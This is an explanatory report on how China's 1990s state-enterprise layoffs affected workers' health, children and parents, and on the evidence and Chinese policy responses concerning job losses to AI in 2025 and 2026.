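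China's weaker safety net and scarcer jobs could explain part of the gap, as could chance or sick workers losing their jobs first. A newer American study also suggests the Pennsylvania figures may not be the right benchmark for every layoff. Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, counted layoffs among 7,234 people over 33 working years and then recorded deaths for ten years. One layoff was associated with 18.7 extra deaths per 10,000 people a year, or roughly 19 per 1,000 over the decade, and two or more with 32.6 per 10,000 a year. The uncertainty range for a single layoff is 1 to 36 extra deaths per 10,000 a year, so the study is hardly more precise than the Chinese one. It also covers layoffs of every kind, including cases where an employer singled out individuals.

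### Illness, diet and drinking

*The effects of job displacement on health* (Tian, Gong and Zhang, 2018) used the nutrition survey and fixed-effects models to follow workers who lost their jobs in the restructuring. These workers were more likely to report poor health and to develop chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and stroke. The chronic conditions appeared only in the long run, so a study that stopped after two or three years would have missed them.

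The same people were less likely to have health insurance, less likely to see a doctor when ill and more likely to smoke. These findings fit together, because high blood pressure often goes unnoticed for years and can lead to a stroke if untreated.

Song's team found that diets became less varied soon after a layoff and then recovered, within about three years according to the 2022 abstract. They also found that drinking increased, and the 2024 article reports that heavy drinking was a particular risk for early-career workers. Yang, using the same survey, found no increase in smoking or drinking among laid-off people who lived with older parents. Yang studied a narrower group, but the conflicting results make habits a doubtful explanation for the deaths.

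According to *Gendered Impact of Layoffs on Body Weight Trajectories in Transitional China* (2025), women who lost state jobs were heavier in middle age and gained weight faster afterwards than women who kept theirs, while laid-off men gained weight more slowly as they aged. People who had returned to work accounted for most of the difference. Women who cared for children after the layoff had the least healthy weight in middle age. Finding a new job did not always restore a person's health, so re-employment rates are an imperfect measure of recovery.

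### Depression and memory in later life

People in the retirement survey who had lost a job still reported more depressive symptoms decades later. The survey measures these symptoms with ten questions about the past week, giving a total score from 0 to 30. *Early-Life Involuntary Job Loss and Later-Life Depressive Symptoms in China* (Song and Dong, 2024) found that 32 per cent of 3,653 people had lost a job at least once, and that at age 60 those who had scored 0.53 points higher than the rest. The comparison held current health constant, which would hide part of the effect if job loss had also damaged people's physical health and poor health had made them depressed.

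Song (2025), in *The (Non)Impact of Early-Life Job Loss on Later-Life Depressive Symptoms*, found that people with urban registration who had lost a public-sector job scored 0.91 points higher for depressive symptoms at age 50. The difference persisted into old age. Private-sector job loss had no significant effect, and neither did job loss among people with rural registration. Job losses between the 1990s and the mid-2000s did the most harm.

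A difference of 0.91 points is small for one person, about the same as having one symptom, such as poor sleep, on one or two days a week instead of hardly ever. Across millions of people, it could still push many into serious depression.

The contrast between public and private jobs is less certain than it looks. Fewer people in this generation had worked in the private sector, so a real effect there would be harder to detect. Those who lost private jobs often lost them later, when work was easier to find. Memory may also affect the results, since people reported their job losses long afterwards and depressed people may dwell more on old ones.

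General health shows a similar pattern. Song and Connelly (2022) found in *Involuntary Job Loss and Gendered Health Outcomes in Middle Age* that people who had lost a state-enterprise job rated their health 0.12 points lower on a five-point scale, after allowing for their health in childhood.

In *Economic insecurity exposure and cognitive function in late life*, Luo, Xu and Liang studied memory and reasoning in 4,536 urban adults who were 25 or older when the restructuring began in 1996. They used a difference-in-differences design and measured how much income workers in each province could expect to lose through layoffs. Each additional percentage point of expected loss lowered the test score by 0.09 points. The average expected loss was 11.59 per cent, which implies a fall of about 1.04 points, or 4.9 per cent of the average score of 21.26.

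Luo and colleagues call this a lower bound on the reform's effect, but their margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 9 per cent. The measure also describes conditions in a province, not whether a person lost a job. No one in the sample took the test before the layoffs, so the study cannot track anyone's decline. It can only compare the scores of older people whose provinces fared differently, and other differences between those provinces might also affect the scores.

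### Children's weight and the fear of losing a job

A study of children provides the best Chinese evidence that job insecurity does harm even when no job is lost. Kong and colleagues used the nutrition survey to follow 2,252 urban children aged 4 to 18 in eight provinces. They measured insecurity in each province and year by multiplying the chance of a layoff by the share of pay that a laid-off worker lost. In Liaoning in 1999, the chance was 16 per cent and the share was 84 per cent, which gave state workers an expected loss of about 13 per cent of pay. In Shandong in 2000, the figures were 4 and 77 per cent, for an expected loss of 3 per cent. The measure was the same for every state worker in a province in a given year, which avoided bias from managers choosing whom to dismiss.

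They then compared the children of state workers with other children as the expected loss rose and fell. In the version published in 2019, the typical expected loss added 1.8 kilograms to the weight of a ten-year-old boy of medium build and raised the share of boys who were overweight by 2.2 percentage points. Girls showed no significant change. The draft reported a 4.5-point rise in overweight children, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

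Boys whose parents never lost their jobs also gained weight. In the draft, the effect on them was about a third larger than on all sons of state workers. Kong and colleagues speculate that anxious parents overfed their sons, whom they expected to support them in old age, and that families who had lost a wage were less able to afford this. In the draft, they also found that a higher chance of job loss raised boys' weight, while the size of the income loss made no significant difference.

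The weakness is the small number of children. State workers' children made up 15 per cent of the sample, or about 340, and only around half of those would have been boys. Eight provinces is also few for a method that relies on differences between provinces. Kong and colleagues used a statistical correction for the small number of provinces, but it cannot add information that the survey lacks.

Evidence from Austria supports the idea that downsizing harms people who stay. Winter-Ebmer, Ahammer and Grübl, in *Health Effects of Downsizing Survival*, compared workers who kept their jobs through a mass layoff with others who would go through one a few years later. The first group had worse mental and physical health, and the effect persisted. The researchers attribute it to workers fearing for their own jobs. In China, 67 million state workers kept their jobs, so even a small effect on each could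 add up to as much harm as a large effect on each worker laid off. No comparable Chinese study has measured the health of those who stayed directly.

### Children's health, schooling and careers

Liu and Zhao (2011), in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Health Ten Years After the Massive Layoff*, found that a father's job loss damaged his children's health but a mother's did not. Similarly, in the draft by Kong and colleagues, boys gained weight if their father worked for the state, but the gain was not significant if only their mother did. Mothers in that sample earned 59 per cent of what fathers earned, so families probably lost less money when a mother lost her job. She may also have had more time for the children.

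Parents' layoffs seem to have harmed daughters' education more than sons'. In *Gender Difference in Intergenerational Effects of Laid-off Parents*, Fu, Zhu and Cheng studied adults who had been under 18 at some point between 1991 and 2004, and measured how many years of childhood each person had spent after a parent's layoff. The more years a girl had spent after her father's layoff, the less education she received and the more likely she was to do manual work. Boys' education did not suffer, and it improved after a mother's layoff. The researchers think that when money was short, families protected their sons' education and daughters were more likely to leave school to earn money.

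Neither daughters nor sons earned less as adults, but Fu and colleagues measured earnings between 2006 and 2015, when many of these people were in their twenties. The earnings advantage of a better education usually grows with age, so a gap could appear later.

### Ageing parents

Older people in China often depended on their grown-up children, especially if they had no pension. Yang's study covers people aged 50 and over with adult children from 1991 to 2006. In a given survey round, about 15 per cent reported an illness, and a child's layoff raised that share by 4.8 percentage points. The table breaks the result down by the parents' household registration. The ranges, calculated from Yang's standard errors, show how far chance could have moved each estimate.

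| Parents | Observations | Rise in illness (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,900 | 4.8 | 0.0 to 9.6 |
| Rural registration, living in a city | 671 | 13.6 | 0.7 to 26.5 |
| Urban registration | 2,168 | 3.6 | −3.9 to 11.2 |
| Rural registration, living in the countryside | 3,860 | 0.9 | −5.8 to 7.7 |

Parents with rural registration who lived in cities also ate about 13 per cent less protein and 21 per cent less fat after a child's layoff, and they were more likely to be underweight. Household income fell by about a third. Among all parents who fell ill, those with a laid-off child spent much less on treatment, though that result is based on only 303 observations. Laid-off children did as much housework for their parents as before, so Yang concludes that the parents suffered from a lack of money, not of care.

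Spouses may also have suffered, although the evidence comes from outside China. Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, in *In Sickness and in Health*, matched job records to deaths and found 1,100 extra deaths for every 100,000 men who lost their jobs. About 40 per cent of those deaths were among the men's spouses, so a study that follows only the workers would miss them.

### Income, health cover and status

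Lost income is the explanation with the most support from the American data. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated in a 2007 draft that lower average earnings could explain 50 to 75 per cent of the long-term rise in deaths, and less stable earnings about 20 per cent. They based this on how much displacement cut earnings and how strongly low earnings were associated with early death. Sick people also earn less, so the calculation may overstate the role of income. In China, laid-off workers lost earnings for years, and Yang's results for parents fit the income explanation. The results for boys' weight do not, because the risk of a layoff had an effect but the size of the income loss did not.

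The loss of health cover probably best explains the strokes and high blood pressure. Laid-off workers in China saw doctors less often when they were ill. *Health and mass unemployment events*, a review of research on mass layoffs, reports that in Britain, where health care is free, people who stayed out of work long after a redundancy saw their family doctor 57 per cent more often than those who had found new jobs. The comparisons differ, but they suggest that displaced people needed more care in both countries and that many in China went without it. This part of the harm could be much smaller where health insurance does not depend on the employer.

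Song's results on depression seem to favour a third explanation, the loss of the status and security that came with a state job. Public-sector workers had more of both to lose than private-sector workers or rural migrants. But they also lost more money and benefits. Ge and Lehmann found that migrants who lost their jobs did not earn less afterwards, so an explanation based on income would also predict the lack of depression among them.

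The harm from a layoff may have several connected causes. Price, Choi and Lim (2007), who study stress among unemployed Chinese workers, describe a layoff as the first in a series of strains on a family. Money runs short, the search for work begins, husbands and wives swap roles, and the household relies more on relatives. Each strain can make the next one worse, and a survey repeated every few years mostly records the result.

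### Did support payments reduce the harm?

No study of the Chinese layoffs seems to show that the basic living allowance, a buyout or dibao protected anyone's health. Yang comes closest, arguing that pensions and health insurance shielded parents with urban registration, but the estimates do not establish this. The gap between parents in cities with and without urban registration is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could easily be chance. The two groups also differed in much more than their insurance, and the study does not examine payments to the laid-off workers.

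The draft by Kong and colleagues includes an indirect test of whether a more generous allowance helped. They calculated the income loss from the gap between the allowance and the average state wage in each province, so a higher allowance meant a smaller loss. The size of the loss had no significant effect on boys' weight. This is weak evidence against the allowance, because the allowance was low everywhere. Workers in their two examples lost 84 and 77 per cent of their pay, and comparing such similar losses cannot show what a payment worth half the old wage would have done.

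A better test would compare workers who received the allowance with workers in similar enterprises that did not pay it, since whether an enterprise paid had little to do with its workers' health. Researchers could also compare cities that introduced dibao at different dates before 1999.

Research from other countries suggests that a safety net reduces the harm from job loss but does not remove it. Kong and colleagues cite an American study in which adults gained weight as their risk of unemployment rose, but gained less where the safety net was stronger. Finland, like most of Europe, has far more generous unemployment and health insurance than China had in the 1990s. Even so, Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2025), in *Causally informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, found that people displaced in the Finnish recession of the 1990s had higher death rates for up to 30 years.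 Deaths from suicide, violence, alcohol and accidents were higher throughout, while deaths from cancer and heart disease rose only in the later years.

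## Job losses to AI and China's response, 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, researchers had found no sign that AI was destroying jobs on anything like the scale of China's state-enterprise layoffs. The clearest effect so far is in the United States, where employers seem to have hired fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do. Evidence from China comes mostly from individual cases, but the Chinese government has urged caution about how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI.

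### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), uses monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. In the August 2026 revision, which extends the data to June, the gap is 19 per cent.

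The 19 per cent figure is the gap in employment between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, if employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed group, a 19 per cent gap would put the more exposed group at about 89.

Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little came from firms dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell behind mainly in occupations where AI does tasks in a worker's place. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

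The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI existed. It is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers therefore call their results early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

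Payroll records are good for detecting a slowdown in hiring because they show who joined a firm and when. They do not show the firm's reasons or what happened to the people it turned away. Exposure to AI is also measured by occupation, so a firm that has never used AI counts the same as one that uses it every day. For this reason, the Peking University economists Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (李力行, 王安琪, 2026) call for better measures of actual adoption in their review, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*.

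### Graduates, unemployment and pay

Findings on new graduates differ depending on what researchers measured. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by the subject of their degree. In the subjects most exposed to AI, graduates' initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them started work in lower-paying sectors.

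*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no comparable rise in unemployment. It used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026 and looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so the paper compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers. The rate had not jumped, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

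Both findings could be right. A graduate who takes a badly paid job in another sector is not unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu would miss the fall in earnings. Averages could also hide losses in a few subjects. If the most exposed subjects made up a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment would lower the overall figure by only 1 point, which is hard to detect in a survey with few people of that age. Fairlie and Wu looked for higher unemployment in exposed occupations, but the only positive relationship they report is with jobs that people can do remotely. They list four studies that found sizeable declines for young or exposed workers and four that found little effect or other causes.

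Studies also disagree about wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) measured occupations' exposure to AI from actual use of Anthropic's Claude. Across 321 occupations, they found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the most exposed occupations after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that firms adjusted staff numbers and left base pay alone.

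Edlich and Slok's wage result is probably the less reliable of the two. The largest effect was a 24.3 per cent decline among service workers, and there was no significant effect among top earners. Pay in low-wage services rose unusually fast when employers were short of staff after the pandemic and then slowed, so AI may have had little to do with the decline. The two studies conflict less on employment than they seem to, because an average for everyone in an occupation can hide a fall among workers under 26.

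### What employers and workers report

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 per cent more than in October. The figures for AI come from a Chinese summary of the same report, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

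| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,300 | about 3 |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28 |
| January–November 2025 | about 1.15 million | about 55,000 | about 5 |
| January–November 2026 | about 680,000 | 142,393 | 21 |

Employers blamed AI for far more cuts in 2026 than in 2025, while total cuts fell by 41 per cent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The jump from 3 to 28 per cent in a single month suggests that a few large announcements drive the monthly figure. Some of the cuts are years away, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to reduce its product-supply staff by 20 to 30 per cent through automation by 2030. Consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI as a reason for cuts, as technology companies do.

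A firm's stated reason for layoffs may also be false. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat for firms that wanted to downsize anyway. He invests in technology companies, but firms do have a reason to blame AI, because it sounds better to shareholders than weak sales. The count can also be too low, because firms that stop recruiting announce nothing, and reduced hiring is the main effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

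Workers report more job losses to AI than employers do. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov poll 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent said AI had helped them get a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three per cent of a workforce of about 160 million would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. But only about 40 people in the sample reported losing a job to AI, and dismissed workers often cannot know their employer's real reason.

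Data on the wider job market are also mixed. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment may have fallen because some people stopped looking for work, as many did in Chinese cities after 1995. The jobs and unemployment figures also come from separate surveys, which often disagree for a month or two.

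### Quiet dismissals in China

In China, reports of job loss to AI come mainly from workers, recruiters and journalists. A 26-year-old contractor in Hangzhou told Reuters that her employer, a large internet firm, began dismissing contractors in March 2026 after ordering staff to use AI tools, including OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China that year. Once people had written their workflows into OpenClaw, she said, the firm could basically fire them. The firm also reduced its graduate hiring. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) attributes the quietness of such layoffs to Beijing's wish for firms to adopt AI quickly without pushing out so many workers that it threatens stability.

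Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Fu, 2026), also describes a translator who said that pay in his trade had fallen by more than half, and a company that dismissed about half of its 13 scriptwriters. The timing of Fei's dismissal suggests that AI played a part, but the economy was also slowing, and firms had other reasons to save money.

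Where evidence is missing, rumours sometimes take its place. In May 2026 the delivery company Meituan denied a rumour, spread through screenshots, that it would cut up to half of its product roles. *For China’s tech workers, AI ‘optimisation’ sounds like ‘unemployment’* (Chen, 2026) cites internal sources and recruiters as saying that companies including Baidu and Xiaomi had been trimming their teams. Staff dread the word *youhua*, "optimisation", which Chinese technology firms use for layoffs much as state enterprises once used *xiagang*.

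Of China's official figures, youth unemployment is the one people most often connect with AI. Among 16- to 24-year-olds who are not students, it was 18.9 per cent in August 2025 and 16.9 per cent in March 2026, according to Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*. The rate for all urban workers is around 5 per cent. Scanlon calls the fall modest, but the two months are not really comparable because many new graduates start looking for work in August. She also lists weak private hiring and the property slump among the causes of youth unemployment. The rate was already high before firms had AI agents that could replace workers, reaching 21.3 per cent in mid-2023 under an older definition.

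Chinese industry has adopted AI quickly. The share of industrial enterprises that told the research firm IDC they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. The official figure is lower, at just over 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. Cheap labour still slows adoption at some firms. In *China on AI Job Loss*, Stephen G. cites a clothing manufacturer who left his automated line idle because it cost too much to start up, so he kept his experienced workers instead.

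### How officials became worried

Matt Sheehan runs small surveys in which about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy rank AI's risks. They ranked its effect on jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. He calls the surveys very unscientific, but policy documents changed in the same direction.

Scanlon traces the change in officials' attitude to job loss partly to Wuhan, where Baidu began rolling out driverless taxis in 2024. That June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the phrase spread online after one of the cars hit a pedestrian. Several people in the policy community separately told him that the episode made officials take job loss seriously. One also said that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly booking and cancelling rides, but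 he found no record of this. Scanlon reports that the authorities then spent several months refusing to approve new Baidu vehicles or the service's expansion to other cities.

The reaction seems out of proportion to an accident in which nobody was badly hurt. Matt Sheehan's explanation is that the party watches closely for collective action over economic grievances, and that people were already anxious about jobs and pay because the economy had not recovered properly from the pandemic.

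### From the promise of January 2026 to the October guidelines

Official policy moved towards caution in steps, while the drive for adoption continued.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | In its "AI+" plan, the State Council seeks AI use above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and asks for assessments of the risk to jobs |
| December 2025 | Beijing's labour bureau publicises a ruling against a company that replaced an employee with AI |
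| 27 January 2026 | The labour ministry promises a document on AI and employment |
| March 2026 | The government undertakes in its Five-Year Plan to address the effect of AI on jobs |
| June 2026 | The State Council issues a five-year employment plan that includes tracking AI's effects |
| 23 October 2026 | The State Council's General Office publishes the guidelines |

The Beijing ruling has attracted the most attention. A technology company eliminated an employee's post and argued that AI was a "material change" in the circumstances on which the contract was based, which is a ground for dismissal under the Labour Contract Law. The arbitrator rejected this because a material change had to be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, and adopting AI was the company's own business decision. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). The arbitration authority added that employers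 should first try changing the contract, retraining the employee or finding them another post.

Scanlon calls this a court ruling, but Stephen G. and Matt Sheehan both describe labour arbitration, which normally comes before a lawsuit. The case is likely to guide arbitrators in Beijing, and a lawyer there told Stephen G. that it could influence other provinces. It does not prevent employers from cutting jobs because of AI. They may still be able to use the law's separate rules on mass dismissals, and they can avoid dismissals by letting short contracts run out or by using agency workers. Contractors like the woman in Hangzhou would probably gain nothing from the ruling.

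Anecdotal accounts also differ on whether workers enforce such rights. Commenters on the forum Zhihu described colleagues who would not go to arbitration because a record of it might put off future employers, and noted that a losing company pays little more than it already owed. A friend of Matt Sheehan's said that workers bring these cases often and win them.

The labour ministry took nine months to fulfil a promise it made in January 2026, reported in Li's (2026) *New policies seek to boost employment*. In June the State Council issued a five-year employment plan that pledged to stabilise jobs in light manufacturing, textiles, foreign trade and construction and to prevent large-scale unemployment, according to Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable*. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* reports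 that the plan also orders officials to monitor how AI creates and destroys jobs.

The October guidelines cover 18 tasks in six areas. The full Chinese text, published by Yicai (2026), includes these measures on displacement:

- Local governments should be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and give priority to posts that are dangerous or hard to fill.
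- Firms deploying AI on a large scale are encouraged to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn the affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.
- Where a project needs market-access approval and could cost many jobs, officials must assess the employment risk during the same review. For other projects they may decide according to local conditions.
- Insured workers who lose their jobs should receive unemployment benefit in full and on time.
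- The government will add AI to the risks covered by its existing plans for preventing mass unemployment, and carry out a special survey of AI's effects on jobs.

In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, a survey of the debate among Chinese economists, Farquharson (2026) considers it new for officials to call so clearly for slower adoption, but judges that policy overall still strongly favours AI. The State Council's wording supports both points. It sets no length for the buffer period, no penalty for firms that ignore it and no budget for the promised help. In 2025, Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the national legislature, had proposed firmer measures, including a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs and a special unemployment insurance scheme for job losses to AI. The promise of full unemployment benefit also does little for people without insurance, who in 2026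 include many gig workers.

### Retraining and new occupations

State media mostly answer fears about AI by pointing to new kinds of work. In *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？*, a commentary written after the January announcement, Qiu Chaoyi (邱超奕, 2026) asks whether people can still hold on to their "rice bowls", or jobs. Qiu accepts that AI may take over standardised and entry-level jobs, but argues that earlier technologies created more work than they destroyed. He cites the more than 70 new occupations China recognised in five years and the 12.67 million urban jobs it added in 2025. The jobs figure counts people starting work but does not subtract those dismissed, so it would look healthy even if AI were displacing many workers.

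Another commentary, *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), cites 3.5 openings for every qualified AI technician and a government target of more than 10 million subsidised training places for 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that AI-related job postings on the recruitment platform Maimai grew by 789 per cent. It gives no starting number, so the figure shows that the field grew quickly but not how many people it could employ.

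Many of the new jobs also seem poor. Farquharson describes social media users who trained as data annotators, who label the material AI systems learn from. These users complain of low pay, repetitive work and certificates that employers don't value. New work can also replace old work, as it has with AI-generated short dramas, which the state supports with grants. Production of live-action short dramas fell by about 75 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, while the AI versions suffered from oversupply and a backlash from viewers. The authorities have since begun to support human actors again.

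### Falling demand and the question of money

Most economists in Farquharson's survey expect AI to hurt employment in the near term, though they disagree about the long run. They mainly fear a spiral in which firms with weak sales use AI to cut costs and the workers they replace spend less. Sales and prices then fall further, which gives other firms a reason to replace their own staff. The argument depends on displaced workers not quickly finding jobs with similar pay. If they do, the lower costs make the economy more productive.

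An ageing population could weaken or strengthen the spiral. Xuenan Cao, a professor at San Francisco Bay University quoted by Chan and Fu, expects automation to make up for part of the decline in the workforce. Some of the Chinese economists worry that ageing will encourage automation while reducing demand for the services that might employ displaced workers.

The same economists doubt that the state can pay for wide support or mass retraining. One warned that gradual reform of social security could take ten to twenty years, and that falling prices might be entrenched by then. Local finances support this doubt. Stephen G. quotes a saying among local civil servants, who once expected at least six months' wages a year and hoped for eight, and now expect three and hope for six. He contrasts this with Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, during the cuts that began in 2016. Central money, local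 funds and state firms together paid for early retirement and severance there, and by 2020 the chemical industry employed more people than coal mining. It is unclear which industry would provide similar jobs for displaced office workers.

State enterprises could hire more people, and some regions already require at least half of the enterprises' new recruits to be recent graduates. But one group of economists found in 2023 that the employment gains from government subsidies reversed a year after firms received the money.

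Several proposals try to avoid the budget problem:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Skills accounts for retraining | The state, employers and workers together | Needs jobs worth training for |
| "Robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI | AI companies | May discourage firms from upgrading production |
| Extra tax of 0.5 to 3 per cent for unemployment benefits | Firms that automate | Adds costs when profits are thin |
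| Reinvesting part of the savings from automation in training | Firms that automate | Savings are hard to measure |

Lü Guoquan, chief of staff of the official trade union federation, proposed the last two, which he based on practices in Spain, South Korea and Japan. He also suggested barring firms from replacing more than 30 per cent of the workers in a single position.

Money may not be the only obstacle. Matt Sheehan points out that Xi Jinping has warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" and criticised Latin American governments for creating a class of people who live without working. A tax on AI profits could overcome an objection that is mainly about cost, but it would change little if the objection is to what benefits do to people. Some economists would go further than the government. Cai Fang, probably China's best-known labour economist, argued in February 2026 that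 the state should explore a universal basic income and subsidise traditionally low-productivity work such as the performing arts. In October, Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reported that he called the effect of AI highly uncertain and urged the government to prepare before it arrived.

### The layoffs in memory

In one international comparison, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45 per cent in the United States. In *Boarding China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk essay, Zilan Qian (2026) argues against reading the Chinese result as simple enthusiasm. On her account, people learned in the 1990s that disruption was inevitable and that they could only adapt. Someone who rushes to learn an AI tool out of fear looks the same in a poll as someone who is excited by it.

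Memories of the period differ by region. In Shenyang's Tiexi district, once a showpiece of heavy industry, enterprises laid off half of the 300,000 industrial workers. In the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, output grew almost eightfold in ten years and millions of people found factory jobs. Songs reflect both experiences. In "New Boy" (1999), Pu Shu promised a painless future with Windows 98, while in "Killing the One from Shijiazhuang" (2010), the band Omnipotent Youth Society described a great building collapsing after thirty years of the same life.

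Qian writes that more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. This figure is doubtful because it matches the total an official journal reached in 2000 by counting some people twice.

Other evidence fits her argument. An analyst in Beijing told Chan and Fu that people who feared replacement, or had already left their jobs, were often eager to try starting their own AI businesses. Fei, the dismissed programmer, thought AI might be a disaster but said that "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". Neither he nor the analyst mentioned the 1990s, however, and someone with no family memory of the layoffs might act the same way in a weak job market. Heavy official promotion of AI and decades of rising incomes could also produce favourable polls. A survey comparing similar families with and without experience of the layoffs would help to separate these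 explanations.

Officials drew a calmer lesson from the same decades and trusted growth to make up for lost jobs, though Matt Sheehan notes that older state workers in the north-east fared badly. Qiu's commentary for state media omits the layoffs from its history. It gives the steam engine, the assembly line and factory robots as examples of past upheaval, and Qiu concludes that none of them caused mass unemployment.

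## How job loss to AI would differ from the state layoffs

China's cities lost roughly thirty million state and collective jobs, at great cost to many workers, while the economy kept growing and the government stayed in power. People who take this as a guide to AI are arguing by analogy, and the argument needs five premises:

1. AI will displace workers on a similar scale and at a similar speed.
2. Displaced workers will have other jobs to move into.
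3. Someone will be able to control when the job losses happen.
4. The people who lose their jobs will be similar.
5. Governments will be able to pay for support.

Most forecasts imply that AI will displace workers more slowly than the state layoffs did, and richer governments could pay for more help. But AI may take over some of the jobs that displaced workers would need, and no single owner can decide when the losses come.

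### Size and speed

State and collective enterprises laid off 25.5 million people from 1998 to 2001, according to Brooks and Tao's 2003 International Monetary Fund paper, *China's Labor Market Performance and Challenges*. Chinese cities had 231.5 million workers in 2000, so enterprises laid off an average of about 2.8 per cent of the urban workforce each year.

In a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs forecast that 9 per cent of American workers, or about 15 million people, would lose their jobs to AI over ten years. He assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15 per cent once firms have fully adopted it, and uses the record of past technologies to estimate how many workers lose their jobs for each point of extra productivity. Briggs also expects slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace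 one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation by 2035, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that he expected net job losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent within five years. But Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years.

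| | People affected | Period | Share of workforce per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's state and collective layoffs | 25.5 million | 1998–2001 | 2.8 |
| Briggs | 15 million | 10 years | 0.9 |
| Ramírez and colleagues | 6–16 million | About 10 years | 0.4–1.0 |
| Acemoglu | Under 2–4% of jobs, net | 5 years | Under 0.4–0.8 |
| Amodei | Unemployment up 6–16 points | Up to 5 years | At least 1.2–3.2 |

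Only Amodei's forecast comes near the Chinese rate. His figures are based on unemployment starting at about 4 per cent and rising over the full five years. Both his figures and Acemoglu's leave out people who find new work, so the number who would have to change jobs is higher.

Unemployment allows a more direct comparison. Using household data, Feng, Hu and Moffitt found that China's unemployment rate rose by an average of almost one percentage point a year from 1995 to 2002. Briggs expects AI to add less than one point in any year, so the worst year in his forecast would be no worse than an average year in China during that period.

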